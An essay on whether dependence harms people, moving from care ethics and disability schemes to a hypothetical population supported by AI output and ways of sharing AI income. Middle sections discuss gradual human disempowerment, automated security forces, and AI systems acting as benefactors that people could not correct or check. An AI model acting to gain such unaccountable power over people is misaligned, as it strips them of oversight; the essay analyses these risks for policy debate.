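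## Whether dependence is harmful in itself

Most adults in the cash trials had supported themselves before the payments began, but everyone starts life dependent on others, and most people need help again when they are ill or very old. Several philosophers and legal scholars therefore regard dependence as a normal part of life rather than a misfortune or a disgrace. If they are right, the donor islanders may still object to how their benefactor behaves, but needing him does not in itself harm them.

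### Kittay on dependants and their carers

The American philosopher Eva Kittay came to the subject through her daughter Sesha. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) describes Sesha at forty, who cannot speak, read, or walk without help, and who loves music, bathing and good food. She will always depend on others for everything, but with very good care she has a joyful and dignified life. Anyone who thinks dignity requires independence would have to deny that her life is dignified.

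Everyone was almost as dependent as Sesha in early childhood. In *Dependency*, Kittay points out that Fraser and Gordon's history of the word leaves out this kind of dependence. Laws and customs made housewives and paupers dependent, but babies would need to be fed whatever the laws were.

People who care for dependants often come to depend on others themselves. Suppose a woman gives up her job to look after her father, who needs washing and feeding after a stroke. She now needs somebody else to pay the rent. Kittay argues that society owes carers this support. She calls the principle "doulia", after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The baby cannot support the mother in return, so a third party has to.

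Kittay thinks some dependence is harmful. A carer who has to rely on her husband's goodwill for money may be subject to him, and Kittay attributes this to social arrangements that could be different.

But she also thinks that depending on people can be good. The comedian Richard Pryor said multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He could no longer cross a room without help, so he had learned to trust people for the first time. This is a reason not to have rules govern every kind of help, because trusting a helper means relying on someone who could let you down. Pryor could presumably have replaced a helper who let him down, but trust is much riskier for someone who has no other helper.

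### MacIntyre on acknowledging dependence

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people learn to think for themselves only through years of care, teaching and correction by others. For Work / Against Work reproduces a passage in which he says that people need two sets of virtues to flourish, one for reasoning independently and one for acknowledging how much they depend on others. A man who hides his failing eyesight and keeps driving, for example, lacks the virtues of acknowledging dependence.

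MacIntyre also had an answer to the complaint about unpayable debt. InfoVaticana's *Who is my neighbor?* (2025) explains that he thought people repay the care they received when they were dependent by caring for others who now depend on them. The nearest word he could find for this virtue was a Lakota term associated with "uncalculated giving". A man whose mother died before he could help her might nurse an elderly neighbour instead. The donor islanders could likewise repay their debt by looking after one another or taking in shipwrecked sailors, even if the donor never needed anything from them.

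A benefactor may find it convenient if recipients accept their dependence gracefully. George Pullman would have had little to fear from tenants who thought it a virtue to acknowledge that they needed him. Such acceptance could be what Emerson called cost reduction, which leaves people just as exposed. But MacIntyre also wanted people to reason independently, and that should include judging those they rely on, so a tenant can admit to needing the company's house and still say that the rent is too high.

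### Fineman on vulnerability

The American legal scholar Martha Fineman starts from the fact that anyone can fall ill, suffer injury or grow old, whatever their income. Fineman (2017), in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, objects to the phrase "vulnerable populations" because it suggests that other people are invulnerable. Even a surgeon with large savings will need an ambulance, an insurer and a hospital if she breaks her back. Fineman argues that because people recover from such harms with the help of institutions, and law shapes those institutions, the state is responsible for making the institutions respond to human vulnerability.

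Fineman compares carers with soldiers. Society assigns soldiers an essential job, then equips and pays them, but leaves families to find most of the resources for raising children. Critics answered that having a child is a personal choice, like buying a Porsche, and that other people need not subsidize it. Fineman replies that employers and the state need the workers and citizens whom families bring up, and that childless people will one day need nurses whom somebody else has raised.

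In *Understanding the Duty to Care*, Fineman (2024) thinks some relationships, such as those between parents and children or employers and employees, are inevitably unequal, so the law should aim to divide power and responsibility within them fairly. She treats care mainly as a responsibility of the state rather than an individual right. This is risky for recipients, since in *Kagama* the Supreme Court derived power over Native American tribes from a duty to protect them. Fineman wants a democratic state to set the rules, a safeguard the tribes lacked. But claimants who cannot enforce the state's responsibility still depend on officials' willingness to carry it out.

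### The argument from universality

People who admire these writers sometimes draw a simpler argument from them:

1. Everyone is dependent.
2. Nothing universal and unavoidable is a harm.
3. So dependence is not a harm.

Death is an obvious counterexample to the second premise. Kittay herself observes that people dread some inevitable things, such as death, and accept others, such as the need for food, which they have built family life and art around. So the fact that dependence is inevitable cannot show whether it is more like death or the need for food.

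Even if a harm must leave a person worse off than she could otherwise have been, something nobody can avoid altogether can still harm her. Everyone dies, but a woman who dies at thirty when she could have lived to eighty has suffered a harm. Similarly, every baby must depend on somebody, but one who depends on a single exhausted parent may be worse off than one who also has a grandmother next door.

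It is easier to accept the weaker premise that what is true of everybody cannot by itself make some people inferior to others. A man who despises his neighbour for needing help was once unable to feed himself, and may be again. This is a good answer to the complaint about low standing, although the man can still look down on his neighbour for needing help at an age when he does not.

The first premise also uses "dependent" loosely. Everyone needs other people, but the donor islanders are dependent in a stricter sense, because they need one man in particular. A woman who never bakes needs bakers, but in a town with six bakers she does not need any particular one.

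Writers on care may miss this difference because of the examples they start from. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* argues that the typical case an author has in mind affects which aspects of dependency the author notices. Someone thinking of a baby will probably ask how to meet its needs, while someone thinking of a courtier who depends on a king will ask how to restrain the king.

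A defender of the argument can reply that babies are dependent in the strict sense too. They need food that one or two adults control, and they cannot look for other parents. So everyone was once in much the same position as the donor islanders. That is true, but hardly anyone thinks parents should be free to stop feeding a child. The law forbids it, relatives and neighbours may step in, and most parents love their children. If childhood is the model of acceptable dependence, it supports limits on what a benefactor may do.

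In *Social Welfare, Human Dignity, and the Puzzle of What We Owe*, the legal scholar Amy Wax rejects the argument for a different reason. Opponents of work requirements ask how a government can expect poor mothers to be self-sufficient when nobody is. Wax answers that dependence varies in kind and degree, and that it makes sense to discourage some kinds. She thinks a community should help people who cannot support themselves, and that in return they should not ask for its help unnecessarily. A housewife does nothing wrong by this test, because her husband willingly supports her in exchange for what she does for him.

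Wax's test concerns fairness to the people who pay, and it is reasonable for deciding who should draw on public money. But it does not measure the benefactor's power over the dependent, so the housewife passes even if her husband makes her account for every dollar and could leave her with nothing.

### Cockburn's distinctions

Cockburn argues that when governments claim to be ending dependence, they are often choosing between forms of it. He calls dependence personal when someone relies on particular people she knows, and impersonal when she relies on people she doesn't know, such as taxpayers. It is practical when someone else has to decide whether she gets the resource, and structural when she gets it under rules that require no such decision. The examples in the table are illustrations.

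| | Practical: someone decides | Structural: rules decide |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A mother at home who asks her husband for money | A child whose father must pay maintenance under a court order |
| Impersonal | A worker who applies for jobs at large firms | A pensioner whom a statute entitles to payment |

The donor islanders' dependence is personal and practical, while the fund islanders' is mostly impersonal and structural. A single payment can also create more than one kind of dependence. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, normally goes to one member of a couple. If £1,000 a month goes into a husband's account, the household depends on the benefit rules for that income, and his wife also depends on him for her share of it.

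Some theorists prefer to speak of "interdependence", since everyone in a modern economy relies on many strangers. Cockburn agrees that this describes the economy as a whole, but thinks it hides differences within particular relationships. Suppose a dairy farmer sells 90 per cent of his milk to a supermarket that gets 2 per cent of its milk from him. They need each other, but if they quarrel over the price, he may lose his farm, while the supermarket can buy from another farmer.

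Cockburn also applies the word "dependent" to people who are rarely called that. A landlord who lives on rent needs tenants who work and courts that enforce leases. Critics of welfare ask how many recipients would be poor if benefits stopped. Cockburn suggests also asking how many landlords and investors would be poor if the law stopped enforcing rental and loan contracts. Wax would object that an heir lives on a private gift and takes nothing from the common fund. But the heir also relies on inheritance law, which a legislature could change.

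The comparison is fair if the complaint against welfare is that recipients live on other people's work. It doesn't show that owners are in anybody's power. A landlord with fifty tenants loses 2 per cent of his rent if one of them leaves, and he can sell a building if he tires of being a landlord. He needs tenants but seldom has to please any one of them. Under Cockburn's own distinction, the landlord's dependence is structural, whereas a tenant who can't find another home also depends on what the landlord decides.

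### Independent living

Disabled activists in the United States gave "independence" a new meaning in the late 1960s and 1970s. Many founders of the independent living movement were young people with physical disabilities who needed help every day to wash, dress or get out of bed. Judy Heumann, one of the movement's leaders, said that independence meant being able to make one's own decisions, and called it "a mind process not contingent upon a normal body".

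The movement argued that much dependence came from badly designed surroundings. A wheelchair user who needs two people to carry her up some steps will not need them once there is a ramp. But a ramp can't help her dress, so activists also demanded personal assistants who would work under their direction. If an agency sends her helpers, it may decide who comes and when, and she may have to go to bed at eight because a shift ends then. If she employs the helpers herself, she still needs as much help, but she can choose people she likes, stay up until midnight and dismiss anyone who is rough with her.

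Such schemes change who directs the help, so they are a good test of whether control matters apart from need. In a trial that began in the late 1990s, Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey randomly assigned several thousand disabled and older people to ordinary agency care or the offer of a monthly allowance they could use to hire helpers, including relatives. Barbara Carlson and her colleagues reported in 2007 that people offered the allowance were generally more satisfied, had fewer unmet needs and were in no worse health. The results were weaker among older people in Florida, many of whom never received the allowance.

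Part of the improvement probably came from people getting more help. Agencies could not always find workers, and people with an allowance were more likely to have any paid helper. The trial therefore changed the amount of care as well as who controlled it.

An English trial gave a more mixed result. In 2008 Caroline Glendinning and her colleagues reported on 959 people in 13 local authorities, about half of whom were offered a personal budget to spend on their own support. Six months later, those offered a budget felt more in control of their daily lives. Among them, users of mental health services reported a better quality of life, but older people reported lower psychological well-being, and some found it a burden to plan and manage their own care.

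People may reasonably want less control over their help, because control takes effort. Kittay describes research by the psychologist Margret Baltes on old people who accepted help with tasks they could have done themselves only with great difficulty, and so saved their energy for things they enjoyed more. The sociologist Irving Zola, who was disabled, spent years insisting on getting about under his own power, and later thought he had given up too much to do so. On this evidence, people need a say over their help, including the choice to leave the details to somebody else.

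Need still matters when a person directs her own care. If an assistant fails to arrive one morning, someone who can't get out of bed alone has to stay there, whatever her contract with him says. She may also control her helpers without controlling the money used to pay them. From 1988 the British government's Independent Living Fund helped severely disabled people to employ their own assistants. Its users, who numbered about 18,000 by 2015, could not stop the government from closing it that year and passing the money to local councils and the devolved governments. English councils did not have to spend the money on the fund's former users.

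When disabled people direct their own care, dependence can also shift onto the assistant. Kittay asks what independence is left to those who wash and dress them if others treat these workers as mere instruments. A poorly paid assistant who fears dismissal may depend more on her disabled employer than he does on her. Good wages and a contract that protects both of them would reduce this danger, but would also make each hour of help more expensive.

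### People who cannot direct their care

Heumann's definition doesn't fit Sesha, who can't interview a helper or explain what she wants done. Kittay worries that if independence means making one's own decisions, people with severe cognitive disabilities will look like failures even among disabled people. The American trial let participants name a representative, often a relative, to manage their allowance. This can work well, but it gives the representative the discretion that the agency used to have.

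A baby or a woman like Sesha cannot flatter a benefactor to keep his support, or feel that she owes him gratitude, so the complaints about guarded conduct and debt hardly apply to her. But she is more exposed to neglect than other people because she can't report it or leave. She needs carers who notice what she enjoys and what hurts her, and no legal right can guarantee that attention.

Affection makes such attention more likely, but a parent may misread a child's wishes or die before her. Some disability services use person-centred planning, in which relatives, friends and helpers work out together what the person wants, so that no single carer decides alone. If one of them is wrong or unkind, the others can notice. This gives Sesha some protection against the people she depends on, which is what Heumann's followers wanted when they asked to hire their own helpers, though it doesn't make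 her independent in Heumann's sense.

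## A population supported by AI output

People who cannot support themselves usually live among people who can. A disabled man's assistants earn wages, and a pensioner's neighbours pay the taxes that fund her pension. In a supported population, hardly anyone could earn a living, because AI systems would produce nearly everything and most people could not sell their labour. Everyone would still have good food, housing and medical care, so any complaint these people had would have to come from something other than deprivation.

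No such population exists today. In *Job Market Shows Signs of Strength as Hiring Picks Up*, Rainey (2026) reports that American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and that unemployment was 4.1 per cent and had been below 4.5 per cent for 61 months. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the week to 28 November, according to Carew's *US yields close to flat as investors await November jobs report*.

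Later AI systems could still change this. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers it highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. If labour's share of income fell steeply, wages would gradually stop being people's main source of income. Machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work, so plumbers might keep their jobs well after accountants had lost theirs.

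### Emerson's four remedies

Emerson's four balancing operations would all be harder for a supported population than for the weaker parties he had in mind. Nobody can give up food, and people who had grown up with excellent free medicine would not easily do without it.

Finding another supplier looks more promising. People no employer wanted could still grow food, cut hair and build houses for one another, as they did before AI systems existed. But they would need land, energy and materials, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems might outcompete people for these. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once automation seems likely, so people might have forgotten how to do much of this work by the time they needed to.

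The benefactor might also come to value something that only recipients can give, such as admiration or songs written by people. But a rich owner could get these from a few hundred people, and everyone else would be as dependent as before.

Workers acting together would have much less to withhold than they do now. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. If a tenth of workers went on strike and output fell in proportion to their pay, the country would lose about 6 per cent of its output. If labour's share were 1 per cent, it would lose about 0.1 per cent. Some strikes, such as the one by Kuwait's oil workers in 2016, cost far more than the strikers' wages, but only because other production depends on the strikers' jobs. A few engineers might still hold such jobs in an automated economy, but they might use their leverage only for themselves.

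### Gradual disempowerment

Much writing about AI risk concerns systems that suddenly escape human control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control slowly, without any AI system rebelling, because institutions would stop needing them. On their account, states serve citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because states cannot function without them. People tend to overlook the second reason because they have never seen a state that could do without its citizens. AI could loosen three ties between the two:

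- Taxes: a government that lives on its citizens' earnings has reason to educate them and keep them productive. It would have less reason if most of its revenue came from AI profits.
- Security forces: soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a ruler who harms the population they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both checks, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew.
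- Legal administration: human officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems drafted and interpreted it, the law might become too complex for people to use without AI help.

This could happen without anyone intending it. A state that kept people in these roles might fall behind rivals that replaced them, so each state would have a reason to automate even if its leaders disliked the outcome.

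A population supported by AI output would be in roughly the position that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI activities had made land and energy too expensive. State redistribution might prevent that, but it would give the state economic leverage over everyone who relied on the payments.

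The argument is that governments would have less incentive to look after people, but they would not necessarily start to neglect them. Being needed has also sometimes protected people poorly, because labour gives them leverage only if they are free to withhold it. American planters depended on the labour of enslaved people, and this gave the planters a reason to use force rather than grant rights.

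### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as existing examples of governments that need their citizens less. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) go further in *Position*, writing that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, largely because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies are a useful comparison because their citizens are mostly comfortable and have little say in how they are governed.

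But the labour markets of the smaller Gulf states do not fit well with the argument that governments look after whoever they need most. Foreigners do most of the work in private firms there, yet citizens receive the grants and houses. Citizenship, family ties and rulers' fear of unrest evidently matter too.

In some ways, a fully automated state would have more power than an oil state, because Gulf rulers still need people to guard palaces, run ministries and operate refineries, and these people can refuse. In other ways the comparison is too gloomy, because the Gulf monarchies were not democracies when they found oil, whereas many countries that adopt AI already have elections and independent courts. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But most Norwegian adults work and pay tax on their wages, so Norway does not show what happens when a democracy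 needs neither its citizens' labour nor their taxes.

### Dependent spouses and Gulf citizens

Nobody can yet study a population supported by AI output, so four researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind reviewed research on people who already live without ordinary jobs or do not need them (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026, *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*). They treat financially dependent spouses as a guide to what might happen if people came to rely on the state or on centralized AI production for their material needs.

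One study in the review found that financial independence enabled women to leave unhappy marriages, without making divorce more likely among women who were satisfied. Another found that after divorces past the age of 50, women's standard of living fell by an average of 45 per cent and men's by 21 per cent, partly because many of the women had given up years of paid work to raise children. If a couple had each lived on the equivalent of $50,000 a year while married, those average falls would leave her living on $27,500 and him on $39,500. She might have been content throughout the marriage and learned only when it ended how few alternatives she had.

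The review also reports that Arab public-sector workers were happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector workers. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to public objections with more repression. Chan and colleagues conclude that people supported by the state can have high well-being but be less able to cope when that support changes.

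Neither dependent spouses nor Gulf employees closely match a population supported by AI output, as the researchers acknowledge. A divorced woman can look for work or marry again, while a supported population might have no similar options. Dependent spouses also often cook, clean and raise children, so their partners need them in a way that the owner of an automated farm would not need the people it fed. The contented Gulf employees had jobs. The evidence on spouses therefore shows how dependence reduces people's options better than it predicts how people would feel if nearly everyone were dependent.

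### What leverage would remain

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) says people can check the state through voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone who broke a law they think is unjust. An unemployed person can use any of them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

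Votes would be the most valuable of these, since a supported population would be nearly the whole electorate. Payments might not make voters docile. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites earlier research in which income transfers and generous welfare did not appear to reduce the political backlash against disruptive technology. But an election protects people only if the losers give up office, and a president who refuses to leave normally needs the support of soldiers and officials. If machines did their jobs, he would need the support only of whoever controlled the machines.

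Legal rights have a similar weakness, and they can also be slow. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. It says poor people found it practically impossible to challenge the notices until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. That is a little too bleak, because a recipient took the government to court in 2019 and it conceded that her debt was unlawful, then later repaid hundreds of thousands of people. But the scheme had been running for more than three years by the time the government conceded.

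Numbers and force would help people who could still block a road or storm a palace, but they would help less against automated police. Public approval might influence a leader who wanted to be loved, though he could settle for applause from his supporters. So people's strongest remaining leverage might come from keeping humans in jobs where refusal matters, such as judge, soldier and election official, even after machines could do them more cheaply.

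### The pensioner reply

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that it may be too fatalistic to fear that governments will abandon people whose labour is worthless. Essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including the destitute, disabled people and above all the elderly.

Trammell and Ho also explain how taxes could continue without workers. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organize against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. They keep paying because the same would happen to them if they stopped. The recipients don't have to be useful to anyone for this to work. But Trammell and Ho see why people might want a firmer guarantee than a carefully balanced game among the wealthy.

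How far pensions support this reply depends on why governments keep paying them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and a supported population could too, as long as elections still decided who governed. Pensioners also have working relatives. If a government halved pensions, many employees would have to support their parents, and employees can strike or withhold taxes. In a supported population, adult children would have no wages either, so this protection would mostly disappear.

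Claims based on past work would fade more slowly. A man who had worked for thirty years before machines replaced him could say he had earned his keep, but his granddaughter, born afterwards, could not. Nearly everyone who had ever held a job would be dead about eighty years after people's labour stopped being needed. A constitution could turn the first generation's claim into a right that its descendants inherited, but they would then be relying on the law.

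People disabled from birth may be a better test than pensioners, because many have never had a job and they are too few to win an election. Rich countries do support them, which suggests conscience and family feeling help sustain support. But support for small or unpopular groups has been easier to cut. Britain closed the Independent Living Fund, and the US Congress ended poor mothers' federal entitlement to cash aid but kept Social Security. The pensioner reply therefore gives good reason to think support could last for people with no economic value, but much less reason to think it would stay generous if they lost political power.

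### The four complaints

A population supported by AI output would be insecure in an unusual way, because everyone could lose their support at once. When the American government stopped paying food benefits in November 2025, some recipients could borrow from relatives with jobs or go to food banks supported by working neighbours. If everyone's income stopped together, nobody would have wages to share. Separate suppliers and stockpiles of food would reduce this risk.

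How subjected people were would depend on what the benefactor wanted. A benefactor that needed nothing from recipients would have little reason to set conditions. It might still want them not to oppose it, and AI would make opposition easier to find. The Peronists had to rely on neighbours to guess how people had voted, whereas a benefactor using AI might read millions of messages a day. People might then become as cautious as the tenants at Pullman.

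The complaint about debt looks weaker when machines do the work. People usually feel grateful to someone who has chosen to give something up for them, and a machine without feelings gives up nothing. The usual objection to claimants, that they live on other people's work, would also be much weaker. An owner who shared the output could still expect thanks, because he could have kept it. Recipients might answer that developers had trained the systems on millions of people's books, pictures and code, so the payments were partly a return on that work. If AI systems had interests of their own, recipients would face a more troubling question than whether they owed thanks, because the systems might never have agreed to work for them.

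Some evidence bears on whether people would still feel shame if everyone were a recipient. Chan and colleagues describe a German study in which people who had been looking for work became significantly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found a 23 per cent fall in depression after people passed the early retirement age. A British study found that unemployment did less psychological harm to people when their partners, housemates or others of the same sex in their region were also out of work.

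These results suggest that much of the shame comes from failing to do what others expect, so it would probably fade if nobody expected people to work. But during a long transition, if 30 per cent of adults had lost their jobs and the rest still prided themselves on working, the jobless might feel much as they do now. And an end to shame would not restore people's standing as contributors. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, which suggests that many people want something from a job besides income. A gardener could still work for her own pleasure and her neighbours', but she might miss having customers who needed her.

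Even if recipients stopped looking down on one another, they might still rank below the owners. If ten families controlled the AI systems, for example, everyone else might have to defer to them.

### Different benefactors

All these complaints change with the benefactor.

| Benefactor | Recipients' best protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An elected state | Votes and enforceable rights | A majority could exclude a minority |
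| One firm | Laws that a separate state enforces | The state might depend on the firm for revenue |
| A few owners | Competition among the owners | They might agree on the same terms or stop giving together |
| AI systems themselves | Any concern for people that developers had built in | People might be unable to correct the systems if that concern was mistaken |

People supported by an elected state would be in much the same position as the fund islanders, provided that elections still worked. People supported by a single firm would have more reason to fear it. Illinois could make the Pullman company give up its town because the state did not depend on Pullman's taxes. A government that got 80 per cent of its revenue from one AI firm would find it harder to take that firm to court.

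A few owners might support everyone out of habit or mutual pressure. Trammell and Ho imagine a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners value one another's cooperation, and each cooperates only with owners who make a yearly transfer to the rest of the population. An owner who stopped giving would lose the others' cooperation, so each would have a reason to continue. But recipients could do nothing to enforce the arrangement, and the owners might renegotiate it among themselves. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

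If AI systems only followed their owners' instructions, the owners would be the benefactors. The systems would be benefactors only if they decided whether to keep providing for people. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that, if people were lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes this seriously in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024). Following Pettit, he argues that a superintelligent system would dominate people even if it were friendly, leaving them in the position of pets with a kind owner.

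Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Many religious believers accept that they live under a power they cannot check, and do not feel wronged by it. But they usually think God is perfectly good, and nobody would have comparable grounds to trust a system that a company had built. People could ask a friendly system to give up its power to stop providing for them, as the islanders could ask their donor. The islanders could confirm that the donor had done so by having a lawyer read the trust deed, but people who could no longer understand the system might have to take its word.

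## Ways of sharing AI income and the dependence each leaves

If people keep control of AI systems, they will still have to decide how to share the income the systems earn, and some ways of sharing it would leave recipients much more dependent than others. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control recipients get over the capital that produces the income, such as data centres, robots and shares in AI firms. From least control to most, the proposals are philanthropy, a government basic income, a government-owned sovereign wealth fund, and capital that each person owns ("universal basic capital"). In the version that gives recipients the most control, each owner also has a switch that can stop or even destroy a particular machine.

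Economists usually compare ways of sharing AI income by their cost or their effect on inequality. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues, for example, that the most promising ways to reduce inequality permanently include universal basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Two people could each receive $20,000 a year, one from each scheme, and still be in different positions because different people could stop their payments.

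| Scheme | Who can stop the income, and how | What recipients can do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor, simply by deciding to | Appeal to the donor or the public |
| Basic income | The legislature, by changing the law or refusing the money | Vote; sue for what the law still grants |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The legislature or government, through the budget | Vote; sue only if the law gives them a claim to the returns |
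| Individually owned capital | A firm's board, by cutting its dividend; the state, by taxing or seizing shares | Sell, vote as shareholders or sue |
| Owned capital with a switch | The same people, though the owner can retaliate | All of these, and stop the machine |

Philanthropy removes none of Goodin's four conditions for exploitable dependence: unequal power, a vital need, a single supplier and the supplier's discretion over what it provides. Several independent donors would weaken the reliance on a single supplier, though. A basic income takes discretion away from the clerk who pays it but leaves it with the legislature. A wealth fund also leaves politicians in charge of the payments, although it can make the state less dependent on firms. Trammell and Ho point out that a state can tax and regulate firms only where they do business, whereas a shareholder receives dividends wherever a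 firm moves. But foreign governments can freeze shares that a fund holds abroad, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Individual ownership can remove the reliance on a single supplier. Only the switch directly addresses unequal power.

### The republican case for basic income

A basic income looks better compared with what most people live on now. In *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007), Pettit argued that workers with no other income are exposed to an employer's petty abuse and to the threat of dismissal, and that an unconditional income would let them leave. Lovett also supports an unconditional income, because people who cannot meet their basic needs have to accept whatever terms employers, lenders or charities offer. A payment only for the deserving poor would help less, because an official would have to decide who deserved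 it.

Suppose a shop assistant earns $2,500 a month, and the government starts paying every adult $1,000 a month. Ignoring tax, losing her job would still cost her $2,500 a month, so the gap Blau used to measure dependence would stay the same. But she would have $1,000 left for rent and food. Her employer could no longer threaten her vital needs, and she could spend two months looking for a better job instead of taking the first one she found. If she lived on her husband's wages, a payment in her own name would help her in the same way if he stopped supporting her.

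An employer can also single people out more easily than a legislature can. A shop manager can dismiss one assistant for a remark he dislikes. A legislature that pays everyone the same sum could stop paying her only by changing the rule for everyone or excluding her from the people the rule covers, as Kuwait does when it revokes someone's citizenship.

But part of the benefit comes from having two incomes. If the assistant loses either her job or the $1,000, she still has the other. A supported population would have no employers to escape from and no wages to fall back on. The republican case is therefore much stronger for present-day workers than for people whose labour nobody needed.

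### Income without control over production

Gourevitch objected in *The Limits of a Basic Income* (2016) that being able to leave a job does not give workers control over their work. A shop assistant who quits will probably have to take orders from a manager at the next shop. The nineteenth-century labour reformers he has studied wanted workers to own workshops and factories cooperatively.

In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu raises a similar objection about automation. Liu accepts that a basic income would reduce inequality and help people who lost their jobs. But the idea appeals to technology executives partly because it makes automation seem inevitable, when executives choose what to automate. Shops brought in self-checkout machines, for example, to save on wages by shifting work to customers. Firms might automate faster if they expected the state to support the people they dismissed. Those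 people could then ask for a bigger payment, but they would have had no say in the decision to automate their jobs.

This is a good reason to want more than a basic income, but it does not show that workers would be better off without one. Liu's remedies include stronger unions and employee ownership. Unions have little to bargain with once firms stop needing employees, so workers would have to win any lasting control before then. Employee ownership might replace one benefactor with another. If 200 engineers jointly owned an automated farm that fed a million people, they would have no boss, but everyone else would depend on them.

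### Alaska's dividend in court

Alaska's experience shows that a dividend can look secure and still be cut. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues. From 1982 the state paid every eligible resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. A statute set the amount by formula, and Alaskans came to expect the payment every autumn.

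In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Each resident received $1,022, so a family of four received roughly $4,000 less than it would have without the veto. Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued.

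The case depended on a clause of the constitution that forbids the state from reserving revenue in advance for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". According to the Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017), Wielechowski argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the state had to pay the dividend automatically and there was no appropriation for a governor to veto.

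The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Justice Winfree concluded from the amendment's wording and the intentions of those who wrote and approved it that the amendment did not exempt the fund's income from the ban, though he acknowledged that the formula had been in place for over three decades. The legislature therefore had to appropriate the dividend each year like any other spending, and a governor could veto it. A critic quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* complained that both the governor and the legislature could now ignore a statute that required them to pay.

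Alaska's constitution bars politicians from spending the Permanent Fund's capital but gives residents no right to its earnings. Residents can still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature refused to pay that much in most years. Between 2017 and 2025 the dividend ranged from $992 to $3,284, depending on what politicians agreed to pay.

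Walker's veto made Alaskans less secure without making them more subject to him. It cut everyone's dividend by the same amount, so he could not have used it to punish critics or reward flatterers. But few Alaskans live on the dividend. Halving a whole population's only income would be far more serious, even if the governor treated everyone alike.

Wielechowski proposed putting the dividend formula in the constitution, which would require the legislature's approval and then a public vote. The amendment would have prevented the veto, but the state would have had to cut something else or raise taxes. For people who lived entirely on a dividend, a compromise might allow only cuts that fell equally on everyone and began after two years' notice.

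### Shares in one's own name

If Alaskans had owned the fund's investments individually, Walker could not have stopped their dividends with a veto. He would have needed a new tax, or he would have had to take the shares, and American governments must pay compensation when they take private property. This is the main advantage of universal basic capital over a wealth fund.

The protection depends on how widely people spread their holdings. Someone who invests $500,000 equally in 500 firms, each paying a 4 per cent dividend, receives $20,000 a year. If one firm stops its dividend, she loses $40. If she invests it all in one firm, its board can stop her whole income, much as the donor could on the imaginary island. An AI economy might make it hard to spread the risk, because a few firms already dominate the market for advanced AI. If five firms earned 80 per cent of all profits, most of the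 value of even a broad index fund would come from those five.

Owners would also have to decide whether to allow sales. A woman who sold her shares at 25 to pay a debt might have nothing to live on at 50 and would need a benefactor again. Trammell and Ho note that governments might restrict sales to prevent this. But a complete ban would force her to keep shares in a firm even if she distrusted its managers. She would be better protected if she could exchange her shares for shares in other firms but not cash them out.

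Children born after the first distribution would need capital too. They could inherit it, but a child whose parents had lost theirs would get nothing. If the state instead gave every newborn a grant, a legislature could reduce or abolish it for the next generation without taking anything from existing owners, who might have little reason to object.

People could instead use a basic income to buy shares, and Trammell and Ho see the appeal of letting them choose. But some would rely on future payments and buy no shares. This could also harm other people, because a few very rich owners would find it easier to gain political power if hardly anyone else owned capital.

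A democratically run fund may protect people against firms better than individual ownership does. The fund could use all their votes at once to change what a firm does, whereas a hundred million small shareholders will rarely vote together. Individual ownership still protects people better against the state.

### What AI companies and their leaders have offered

None of the offers so far gives the public an income to live on. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund if its stockholders approved. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, perhaps including workers affected by AI. Anthropic chose to make the fund a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that the fund could switch between forms of giving.

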